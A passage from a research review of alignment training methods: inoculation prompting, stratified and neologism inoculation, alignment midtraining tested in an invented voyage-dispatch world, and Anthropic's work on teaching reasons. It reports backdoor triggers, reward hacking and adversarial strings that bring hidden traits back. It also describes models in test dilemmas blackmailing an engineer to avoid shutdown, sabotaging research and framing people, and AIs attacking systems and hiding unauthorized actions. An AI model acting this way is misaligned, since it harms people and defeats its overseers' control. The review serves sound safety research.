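Inoculation can also suppress traits the trainer wants. Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on answers that were both empathetic and playful, and inoculated against playfulness. The model didn't become playful, but it also learned little empathy, because playful answers tend to be empathetic. By the formula, if a request for playfulness raises empathy from 5 to 60 and the examples show it at 90, training adds only 30 to the original 5, leaving empathy at 35.

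The method also struggles when no instruction can bring out the trait. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replaced the instruction with an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained to produce the unwanted trait. They attached it during fine-tuning, kept it fixed, and removed it afterwards. In one test, every training answer was in French, written in a cipher the model didn't know. With an adapter for the cipher, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, though it saw no uncoded French during fine-tuning. An inoculation prompt didn't prevent it from learning the cipher.

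Despite these limits, AI companies use the method. Riché and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic researchers that the method cut emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90% in production training. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) says Anthropic used it in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

### Leaving some examples alone

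Ordinary inoculation never shows the model how to behave when nobody requests the unwanted trait. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, September 2026) proposed stratified inoculation, which shows this using a few clean examples that have the wanted trait but not the unwanted one.

In the experiments, 5% of the examples were clean. These were repeated until they made up 25% of the training, and were paired with prompts that didn't request the unwanted trait. Some of these prompts were neutral, some were irrelevant, and some told the model not to show the trait. The other 75% of the training used mixed examples with the usual inoculation prompt. Like a refund without the receipt check, the clean examples show directly that the unwanted trait is optional.

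The table compares this with inoculating every example, including the same clean 5%. Scores run from 0 to 100. Leakage is the average score for the unwanted trait across six kinds of prompt that don't request it.

| Wanted trait / unwanted trait | Wanted trait, all inoculated | Wanted trait, stratified | Leakage, all inoculated | Leakage, stratified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introducing itself / flattery and undue agreement | 93.6 | 95.4 | 50.7 | 25.3 |
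| French / capitals | 52.9 | 71.2 | 31.1 | 5.2 |
| Stating its confidence / poetic style | 67.9 | 81.0 | 21.0 | 14.1 |
| Historical background / dangerous sports advice | 76.7 | 83.0 | 62.5 | 31.6 |
| Technical terms / harmful financial advice | 87.9 | 80.1 | 79.1 | 28.6 |
| If-then guidance / dangerous medical advice | 82.9 | 90.2 | 72.9 | 29.7 |

Leakage fell in all six cases. The wanted trait scored higher in every case except financial advice, though the differences for introductions and historical background could be due to chance. Leakage for financial advice remained far above the 3.9 that Dymkiewicz and colleagues got from training entirely on clean examples.

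Emergent misalignment also fell, from 28.5% to 12.6% of answers after training on financial advice, from 11.0% to 2.1% for sports, and from 29.3% to 10.6% for medicine. The financial figure is less certain because only about 36% of the stratified models' answers were coherent enough to count.

The clean examples have to show the wanted trait. In the French test, replacing them with ordinary English answers cut the score for French from about 69 to 2. The examples then contrasted French in capital letters with ordinary English, and the model dropped both traits.

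One alternative is to discard the mixed examples and train repeatedly on the clean ones. Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested this with the same total amount of training. On a scale where fully clean training scores 100%, repetition kept 91% of the wanted trait and stratified inoculation kept 97%. Repetition leaked less, but a filter rejected 287 of the 600 answers from its financial models as doubtful or too garbled to score. The mixed examples are therefore useful, but for some tasks the advantage may be too small to justify the risk.

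Leakage rose substantially when mixed examples ended up in the clean group, but inoculating clean examples by mistake had little effect on it. A trainer who isn't sure whether an example is clean should therefore inoculate it.

### A word nobody can type

After stratified inoculation, users can still bring out the trait by asking for it. After the French training, for example, the inoculation prompt brought back capitals with an average score of 90.6. In November 2026, Africa and Holmes proposed replacing the English instruction with a token that users can't type.

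One method adds a new token to the vocabulary, with an embedding that starts as a copy of the one for "thing". It trains only this embedding, on about a thousand pairs of answers to the same requests, one with the unwanted trait and one without. One training question, for example, is which answer contains more of whatever the new word means. The method then fine-tunes the model with the token as the whole inoculation prompt, using clean examples for half of the training. It deletes the token before the model is released, so if a user types the token's spelling, the software splits the text into ordinary tokens.

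Africa and Holmes tested the method on three open models with 27 to 32 billion weights. The fairest comparison is with stratified inoculation, which uses the same examples and differs only in the label. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers when a user typed the English inoculation prompt or a close variant, and how often they kept the wanted trait, historical background.

| Training topic and model | Misaligned, English label | Misaligned, new token | Wanted trait, English label | Wanted trait, new token |
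|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports, Qwen | 27.9% | 0.1% | 96.7% | 98.5% |
| Sports, Gemma | 14.6% | 5.6% | 85.8% | 89.2% |
| Sports, OLMo | 7.2% | 1.0% | 58.7% | 48.8% |
| Finance, Qwen | 33.7% | 0.4% | 93.3% | 98.5% |
| Finance, Gemma | 22.7% | 3.5% | 84.7% | 75.3% |
| Finance, OLMo | 1.5% | 0.2% | 53.3% | 26.5% |

Typing the English prompt is an easy test for the new token, because that prompt was never its label. So Africa and Holmes also tried 21 typed prompts, including translations, malicious personas and imitations of the token. With the new token, none made answers on sports and finance more than 0.02 more dangerous than the original model's, on a scale of 0 to 1. With the English label, the worst prompt raised the danger by as much as 0.51. Training the token's meaning also mattered, because when they left it as a copy of "thing", typing "thing" brought the trait back in Qwen and Gemma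 almost as strongly as the token did.

A more determined attacker can still bring the trait back. Africa and Holmes did so with strings of text found by a search program that had access to the model's weights. On sports, the best string got believable dangerous advice from Gemma in 71% of answers, close to the 78% for the English label, but from Qwen in only 4%. The defence also failed against two other traits. After training on the maths task, Qwen agreed with 27.4% of wrong answers, compared with 17.7% under the original stratified method, and inoculation against abusive replies did no better.

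When Africa and Holmes put the token back, the trait returned, so the training had only hidden it. Another method, gradient routing, stores what the model learns from flagged examples in separate weights and then deletes those weights. The unwanted trait usually leaked less with this method, but the wanted trait could be removed too. After the sports training, Gemma gave historical background, the wanted trait, in 13% of its answers with gradient routing, compared with 89% with the new token.

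### Someone has to name the trait

Every version of inoculation requires the trainer to know in advance which trait is unwanted, and either describe it in an instruction or collect examples of it for an adapter or a new token. Stratified inoculation also requires sorting the examples into clean and mixed. Inoculation doesn't help the model discover which feature was incidental, and it helps little if the trainer identifies the wrong trait, such as food when the problem is ambiance.

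The description doesn't always have to be exact. Tan and colleagues trained a model to misbehave whenever a secret trigger appeared in the user's message. An instruction that described the assistant as evil only in response to "an unusual token" greatly weakened the trigger's effect. The instruction didn't identify the trigger or the examples that contained it, but the trainer still had to suspect that a trigger existed.

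A developer can inoculate against a trait they only suspect is in the data, because a wrong guess does fairly little harm. When Wichers and colleagues inoculated against flaws that the data didn't contain, the models did about as well on their tasks, although the one trained on Reddit replies got worse at following instructions. A developer can also fine-tune once without inoculation, see what goes wrong, and train again with an instruction that describes it. This only works for traits that the developer's tests reveal. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, misalignment that didn't show up on the standard questions appeared when they asked for a Python string.

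## Fine-tuning examples that fit two motives

With inoculation prompting, developers tell a model which trait in its examples to ignore. But examples can be right in every respect without showing why they are right, for instance if a shop's policy and its costs favour the same decision on every refund request.

One proposed remedy is to teach the model the reasons for a behavior before training it on examples. Developers normally train a language model on huge amounts of ordinary text (pretraining) and then on examples of how an assistant should behave. Alignment midtraining adds a stage in between, where the model trains on documents about the rules or values its developers want it to have. They hope these documents will shape what it learns from ambiguous examples. *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an invented world in which an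 AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages.

### One crew, two reasons

The clerk can choose a crew by following a charter or by maximising profit. Under the charter, a crew qualifies if it is skilled enough for the voyage, has made fewer than three runs that week, and has any specialty the voyage needs. The job goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest runs that year. Ties go to the crew that has waited longest since its last job, then to the one with the most deferrals that quarter, then to the one with the lowest registry number. The charter has no rule about money. Maximising profit means taking the lowest total quote, because the payment for each voyage is fixed.

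In one training example, a voyage has a difficulty of 4 and five crews bid for it.

| Crew | Skill | Total quote in coins |
|---|---|---|
| Kest | 5 | 405 |
| Uvara | 2 | 510 |
| Ilyan | 3 | 795 |
| Jorra | 2 | 815 |
| Aldren | 3 | 890 |

The right answer is Kest, the only crew with enough skill and also the cheapest. The training example gives this answer in a single line, with no explanation. If Kest charged 200 coins more, Uvara would be more profitable, but Kest would still be the right choice under the charter. The researchers created their test cases this way, changing prices until the two motives led to different choices.

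Their main model was GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 110 billion weights. They trained one copy on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, a second on as much text about dispatchers who maximise profit, and a control copy on unrelated text. Other AI models wrote the documents, which included memos, blog posts and audit reports. Each set held only about 47.5 million tokens, so the training must have repeated the documents. The researchers then trained all three copies to chat and fine-tuned them on 8,192 ambiguous examples like the one above.

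In some versions, 164 of these examples (2%) were replaced with ones where the two motives led to different answers and the answer given clearly favoured one of them. The table gives the share of test decisions that followed the charter, then the share that followed profit. The remaining answers named another crew or were unreadable.

| Documents read | Ambiguous examples only | 2% favour profit | 2% favour the charter |
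|---|---|---|---|
| About the charter | 90% / 7% | 13% / 82% | 92% / 5% |
| Unrelated | 37% / 55% | 5% / 92% | 77% / 9% |
| About profit | 5% / 92% | 0% / 62% | 38% / 46% |

When all the fine-tuning examples were ambiguous, the documents worked very well, and copies with identical fine-tuning behaved in nearly opposite ways. The examples still mattered, because before fine-tuning the charter copy picked the charter's crew only 33% of the time, and about a quarter of its answers were unreadable. The examples seem to have taught the model how to do the job, while the documents determined which rule it used.

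The 164 clear examples then undid most of this. The charter copy's charter choices fell from 90% to 13%, and the profit copy's profit choices fell from 92% to 46%. Baines and colleagues describe this as a reversal in both directions. That is too strong for GLM, whose profit copy still chose the cheapest crew more often than the crew the charter favoured, but it is true of the two Gemma models they tested, with 12 and 27 billion weights. After reading about profit and seeing 164 examples that favoured the charter, the Gemma models followed the charter 67% and 78% of the time.

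Training on more text about the charter helped only a little. After fine-tuning on the profit examples, GLM followed the charter 17% of the time if it had first been trained on a billion tokens about it, and 13% if it had been trained on about a fifth as many. Most of these figures come from a single training run each, so small differences like this one could be chance.

The clear examples also changed how the model responded to price. After ambiguous examples alone, the charter copy followed the charter no matter how much more the charter's crew cost. After the 164 profit examples, it followed the charter less as the extra cost rose. In the lawn example, this would be like a walker going from treating the rule as a ban to treating it as a penalty.

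### Is giving way a mistake?

Length is a poor measure of evidence, so 164 fine-tuning examples can outweigh 190 million tokens of documents. The paper gives the length of those examples as 45,000, 80,000 or 180,000 tokens in different places, but the documents were at least a thousand times as long by any of these counts. An ambiguous example is equally probable under both motives, so the 8,028 ambiguous examples don't change the odds set by the documents. The only fine-tuning evidence about motive is in the other 164 examples, which all favour profit.

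Suppose a learner is 90% sure that dispatchers follow the charter, and thinks that a dispatcher goes against their own motive 1% of the time. One clear example of a dispatcher choosing profit over the charter multiplies the odds of the profit motive by 0.99 / 0.01 = 99, which raises its probability from 10% to 92%. A second raises it to 99.9%. By this standard, the charter copy's switch to the profit motive was justified. The profit copy's behavior is harder to explain, because it was trained on 164 clear examples of dispatchers following the charter and still chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. The control copy was trained on the same examples and followed the charter 77% of the time, so the charter being harder to apply than a price comparison is probably not the full explanation.

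The learner could not easily have dismissed the 164 examples as slips. Careless record-keeping would have spoiled some of the ambiguous examples too, but none of those has a wrong answer, and every apparent slip picks the cheapest crew. A systematic fault would fit better, such as one clerk who misunderstood the job or someone who tampered with the records, but nothing in the documents gave the learner reason to suspect one.

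A different kind of learner might assume that dispatchers have mixed motives, and try to estimate how often they follow the charter. Suppose it treats the documents as if they were *n* earlier choices, 90% of which followed the charter. After 164 choices that went the other way, its estimate is

0.9*n* / (*n* + 164)

This matches the observed 13% if *n* is about 28. The same calculation for the two Gemma models gives 26 and 12. By this rough estimate, the reading carried about as much weight as a couple of dozen observed choices.

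Baines and colleagues also tried a mixture in which 80% of examples were ambiguous, 10% favoured the charter and 10% favoured profit. A learner who thinks all dispatchers share one motive should find that the two unambiguous sets cancel out, and go back to what the documents said. A learner who expects mixed motives should conclude that dispatchers follow each motive about half the time. The mixture removed most of the documents' effect, which fits the second learner better.

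So the dispatch result isn't good evidence that the model reasons badly, but it may still be a problem for a developer. The developer wants the model to follow the 164 examples if they correct a mistaken set of documents and to ignore them if they got in by accident, and the model has no way to tell which is the case. Real training data is likely to contain some accidental examples. The same sensitivity was useful in stratified inoculation, where a small share of clean examples showed the model that an unwanted trait was optional.

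Another experiment in the same paper looks more like a real overreaction. It repeated earlier work by Chloe Li and colleagues, in which a model read documents about a set of principles and was then trained on about 10,000 answers that applied them. The test put the model in fictional dilemmas where it could do something harmful. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, misbehaved at a rate of 6%, which rose to 31% when the researchers replaced 2% of the answers with ones that went against the principles. This time the other 98% clearly supported the principles, so a learner estimating proportions should have changed its behavior very little. However, the dilemmas were unlike the training questions, so a small change in training could more easily have a large effect.

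The documents did help in that experiment. Without them, the same 2% of opposing answers produced a misbehaviour rate of 65%. A newer model, Qwen3-32B, also took more opposing answers to change, and returned to its original misbehaviour rate only when 80% of the answers opposed the principles.

### Rules that no example needed

A developer can't demonstrate every rule in every situation, so midtraining would be most valuable if it made models follow rules that the later examples leave out. To test this, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on 8,192 examples that clearly favoured the charter. None of the examples depended on the weekly limit or the count of deferrals, two of the charter's clauses that the midtraining documents had covered.

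The models followed the other five clauses almost perfectly, whether or not they had read about the charter. In cases that depended on the two missing clauses, reading about the charter raised GLM's success rate from 19% to 53% and the larger Gemma model's from 26% to 37%.

The Bayesian defence doesn't work here. No example contradicted the weekly limit, so the examples gave no reason to doubt what the documents said about it. A newcomer who had read the shop's rules and then watched a quiet week of refunds wouldn't conclude that the rule for busy days had lapsed. The models may have learned only a five-clause procedure that fitted every example. If so, they made the error of leaving out a binding feature.

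A second invented setting supports the same conclusion. The researchers wrote documents about "Python 4", a fictional programming language in which every line ends with two semicolons and programmers write AND in capitals. They then fine-tuned models on programs that used four of its odd rules and never needed four others. The table shows how often the models used those other four rules in problems that required them.

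| Model | Before fine-tuning | After 256 examples | After 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 12 billion weights | 48% | 25% | 9% |
| Gemma, 31 billion weights | 60% | 59% | 24% |
| GLM, 110 billion weights | 75% | 68% | 50% |

Meanwhile, their use of the four demonstrated rules rose to between 83% and 91%. Fine-tuning therefore weakened rules that the examples never broke. The models might have treated the examples as covering everything, as the preschoolers did with the lesson about the squeaking toy. But the fine-tuning might also just have overwritten earlier learning, as any fine-tuning can.

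The models may have learned partly from examples within the documents. About half of the charter documents worked through a particular case, with named crews and the resulting choice. When the researchers replaced the worked cases for the two missing clauses with general descriptions of the same length, the documents helped less. (The paper gives factors of 0.73 for GLM and 0.35 for the larger Gemma, but it is unclear whether these are the shares of the benefit lost or kept.) In a simpler version of the test, with the smaller Gemma and ambiguous fine-tuning, documents with worked cases raised charter choices from 22% to 65%, while documents without any raised them only to 37%. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to teach good behaviour by description in situations too rare or dangerous to demonstrate.

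### Knowing the charter and choosing the cheap crew

The fine-tuning described so far showed the model the right answer, whereas in reinforcement learning the model proposes its own answers and gets a reward for correct ones. Baines and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on ambiguous voyages with another Gemma model. After ordinary fine-tuning, reading about the charter raised the model's charter choices by 34 percentage points according to the paper's text, or by 20 according to its full results table. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was 8 points, and the models mostly chose the cheapest crew whatever they had read.

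When the model could reason in writing before answering, the documents made a moderate difference at first, and reinforcement learning reduced it slightly. The model sometimes quoted charter phrases found only in the documents, then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the clauses or was ignoring them. It also isn't clear why training on rewards should weaken the charter's influence more than training on model answers does, since on ambiguous voyages both fit either motive equally well. In the Python 4 setting, reinforcement learning with reasoning increased the use of the missing rules, but only to about 20%.

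Interviewing the two GLM copies would have given a developer no reason to prefer one to the other, though one followed the charter 90% of the time and the other 13%. The researchers quizzed both on the charter, with 14 questions for each clause. They also asked both how they would pick a crew and about everyday choices, such as whether a supplier who is owed the next order under a fairness policy should lose it to a cheaper one. The two copies knew the charter about equally well and preferred rules to profit at about the same rate.

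### When the examples come with reasons

The dispatch examples never explain their answers. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened when Anthropic added explanations. Anthropic was trying to correct agentic misalignment, in which a model working on its own in a fictional dilemma does something seriously wrong to achieve its goal. In one scenario, the model blackmails an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of tests, averaged over scenarios about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

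They began with about 10,000 examples (30 million tokens) of an assistant in similar dilemmas, and kept only those in which it resisted temptation. Training on these lowered the rate from 22% to 15%, a small gain for data so close to the test. For the next version, they gave the assistant extra instructions when generating its replies, for example to think carefully about its role and to operate openly within society's rules, and removed the instructions before training. In these replies, the assistant still did the right thing but discussed its values and obligations more often. The best version of this data lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%.

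An assistant may decline to sabotage a rival because it is honest or because it is busy with another task. Both motives predict the same choice in the training example but different choices elsewhere. A written explanation makes some motives much less likely, as when a colleague holding up a receipt says, "I'm checking the date because of the 30-day limit." That would explain the difference between 15% and 3%.

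However, the comparison doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of giving reasons. In a sample from the plainer data, the assistant briefly explains that it is refusing because sabotage would compromise its integrity and might create unpredictable risks. The extra instructions also changed the tone of the replies and which values they mentioned. Dataset size doesn't explain the result, because Kutasov and colleagues found much the same pattern after cutting each dataset to 8,000 examples.

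The most efficient data looked quite different from the test. In these examples, a person faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. One user, who protects a power grid from hackers, asks how much of the network the automatic defences should be able to affect without human approval. Claude declines to name a figure and suggests letting the defences take small, reversible steps by themselves but requiring human approval for anything that could cause a serious outage. Training on 3 million tokens of such advice did as well as training on 85 million tokens of dilemmas, bringing the rate to about 1% (the introduction to the post says zero).

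In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each reply to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than before training, even though the unrevised replies were also advice about ethical problems. The benefit therefore seems to depend on the quality of the reasoning, or on how closely it follows a consistent set of principles.

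Kutasov and colleagues also used a kind of midtraining, training models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. A large set of these reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% in one series of tests, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

### Why the two studies disagree

| | Dispatch experiment | *Teaching Claude Why* |
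|---|---|---|
| Models | Open Gemma and GLM models | Mainly Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, or the models they came from |
| Fine-tuning examples | One-line answers | Long replies, the best of which explain their reasoning |
| Examples that oppose the intended motive | 2% in the main test | None added on purpose |
| Reinforcement learning | Rewards fit either motive | Rewards favour harmless behaviour |
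| Test | The same job, where the motives differ | Fictional dilemmas, plus a broader automated audit |

Most of the disagreement probably comes from the rows about opposing examples and rewards. Anthropic's later training favoured the same kind of behaviour as its documents, so it isn't surprising that the effect lasted. The dispatch models got rewards that were neutral between the motives, or examples that contradicted the documents. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards. Baines and colleagues acknowledge that they used public midtraining methods and that AI companies may have better ones.

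The dispatch study included a small test of giving reasons. The researchers added a sign-off to each answer, such as one saying that the clerk had preserved registry precedence under the charter, and retrained the smaller Gemma model on the ambiguous examples. This had no strong effect, but the sign-offs were stock phrases that didn't explain the choice by anything about the crews. Nobody has yet run the more useful test, in which each answer explains which clause decided the matter and why the price was irrelevant. Giving the larger Gemma model the full list of rules at test time helped, but a reminder to follow the charter that only mentioned it by name didn't help much.

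Explained examples may also carry over better to new situations. Training on the dilemmas reduced misbehaviour in similar dilemmas but didn't improve results on separate audits, so Kutasov and colleagues warn that it could hide a problem without fixing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on the dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on them. The model trained on advice did best on an older version of the broader audit. Anthropic has used these methods, along with other changes, in every Claude model since Opus 4.5.

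Seven months later, another team at the company was less hopeful. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update summarises the team's experience and includes no experiment to compare with the 3% or the 1%. But the team investigates what goes wrong in newer models, and Lindsey mentions recent cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.
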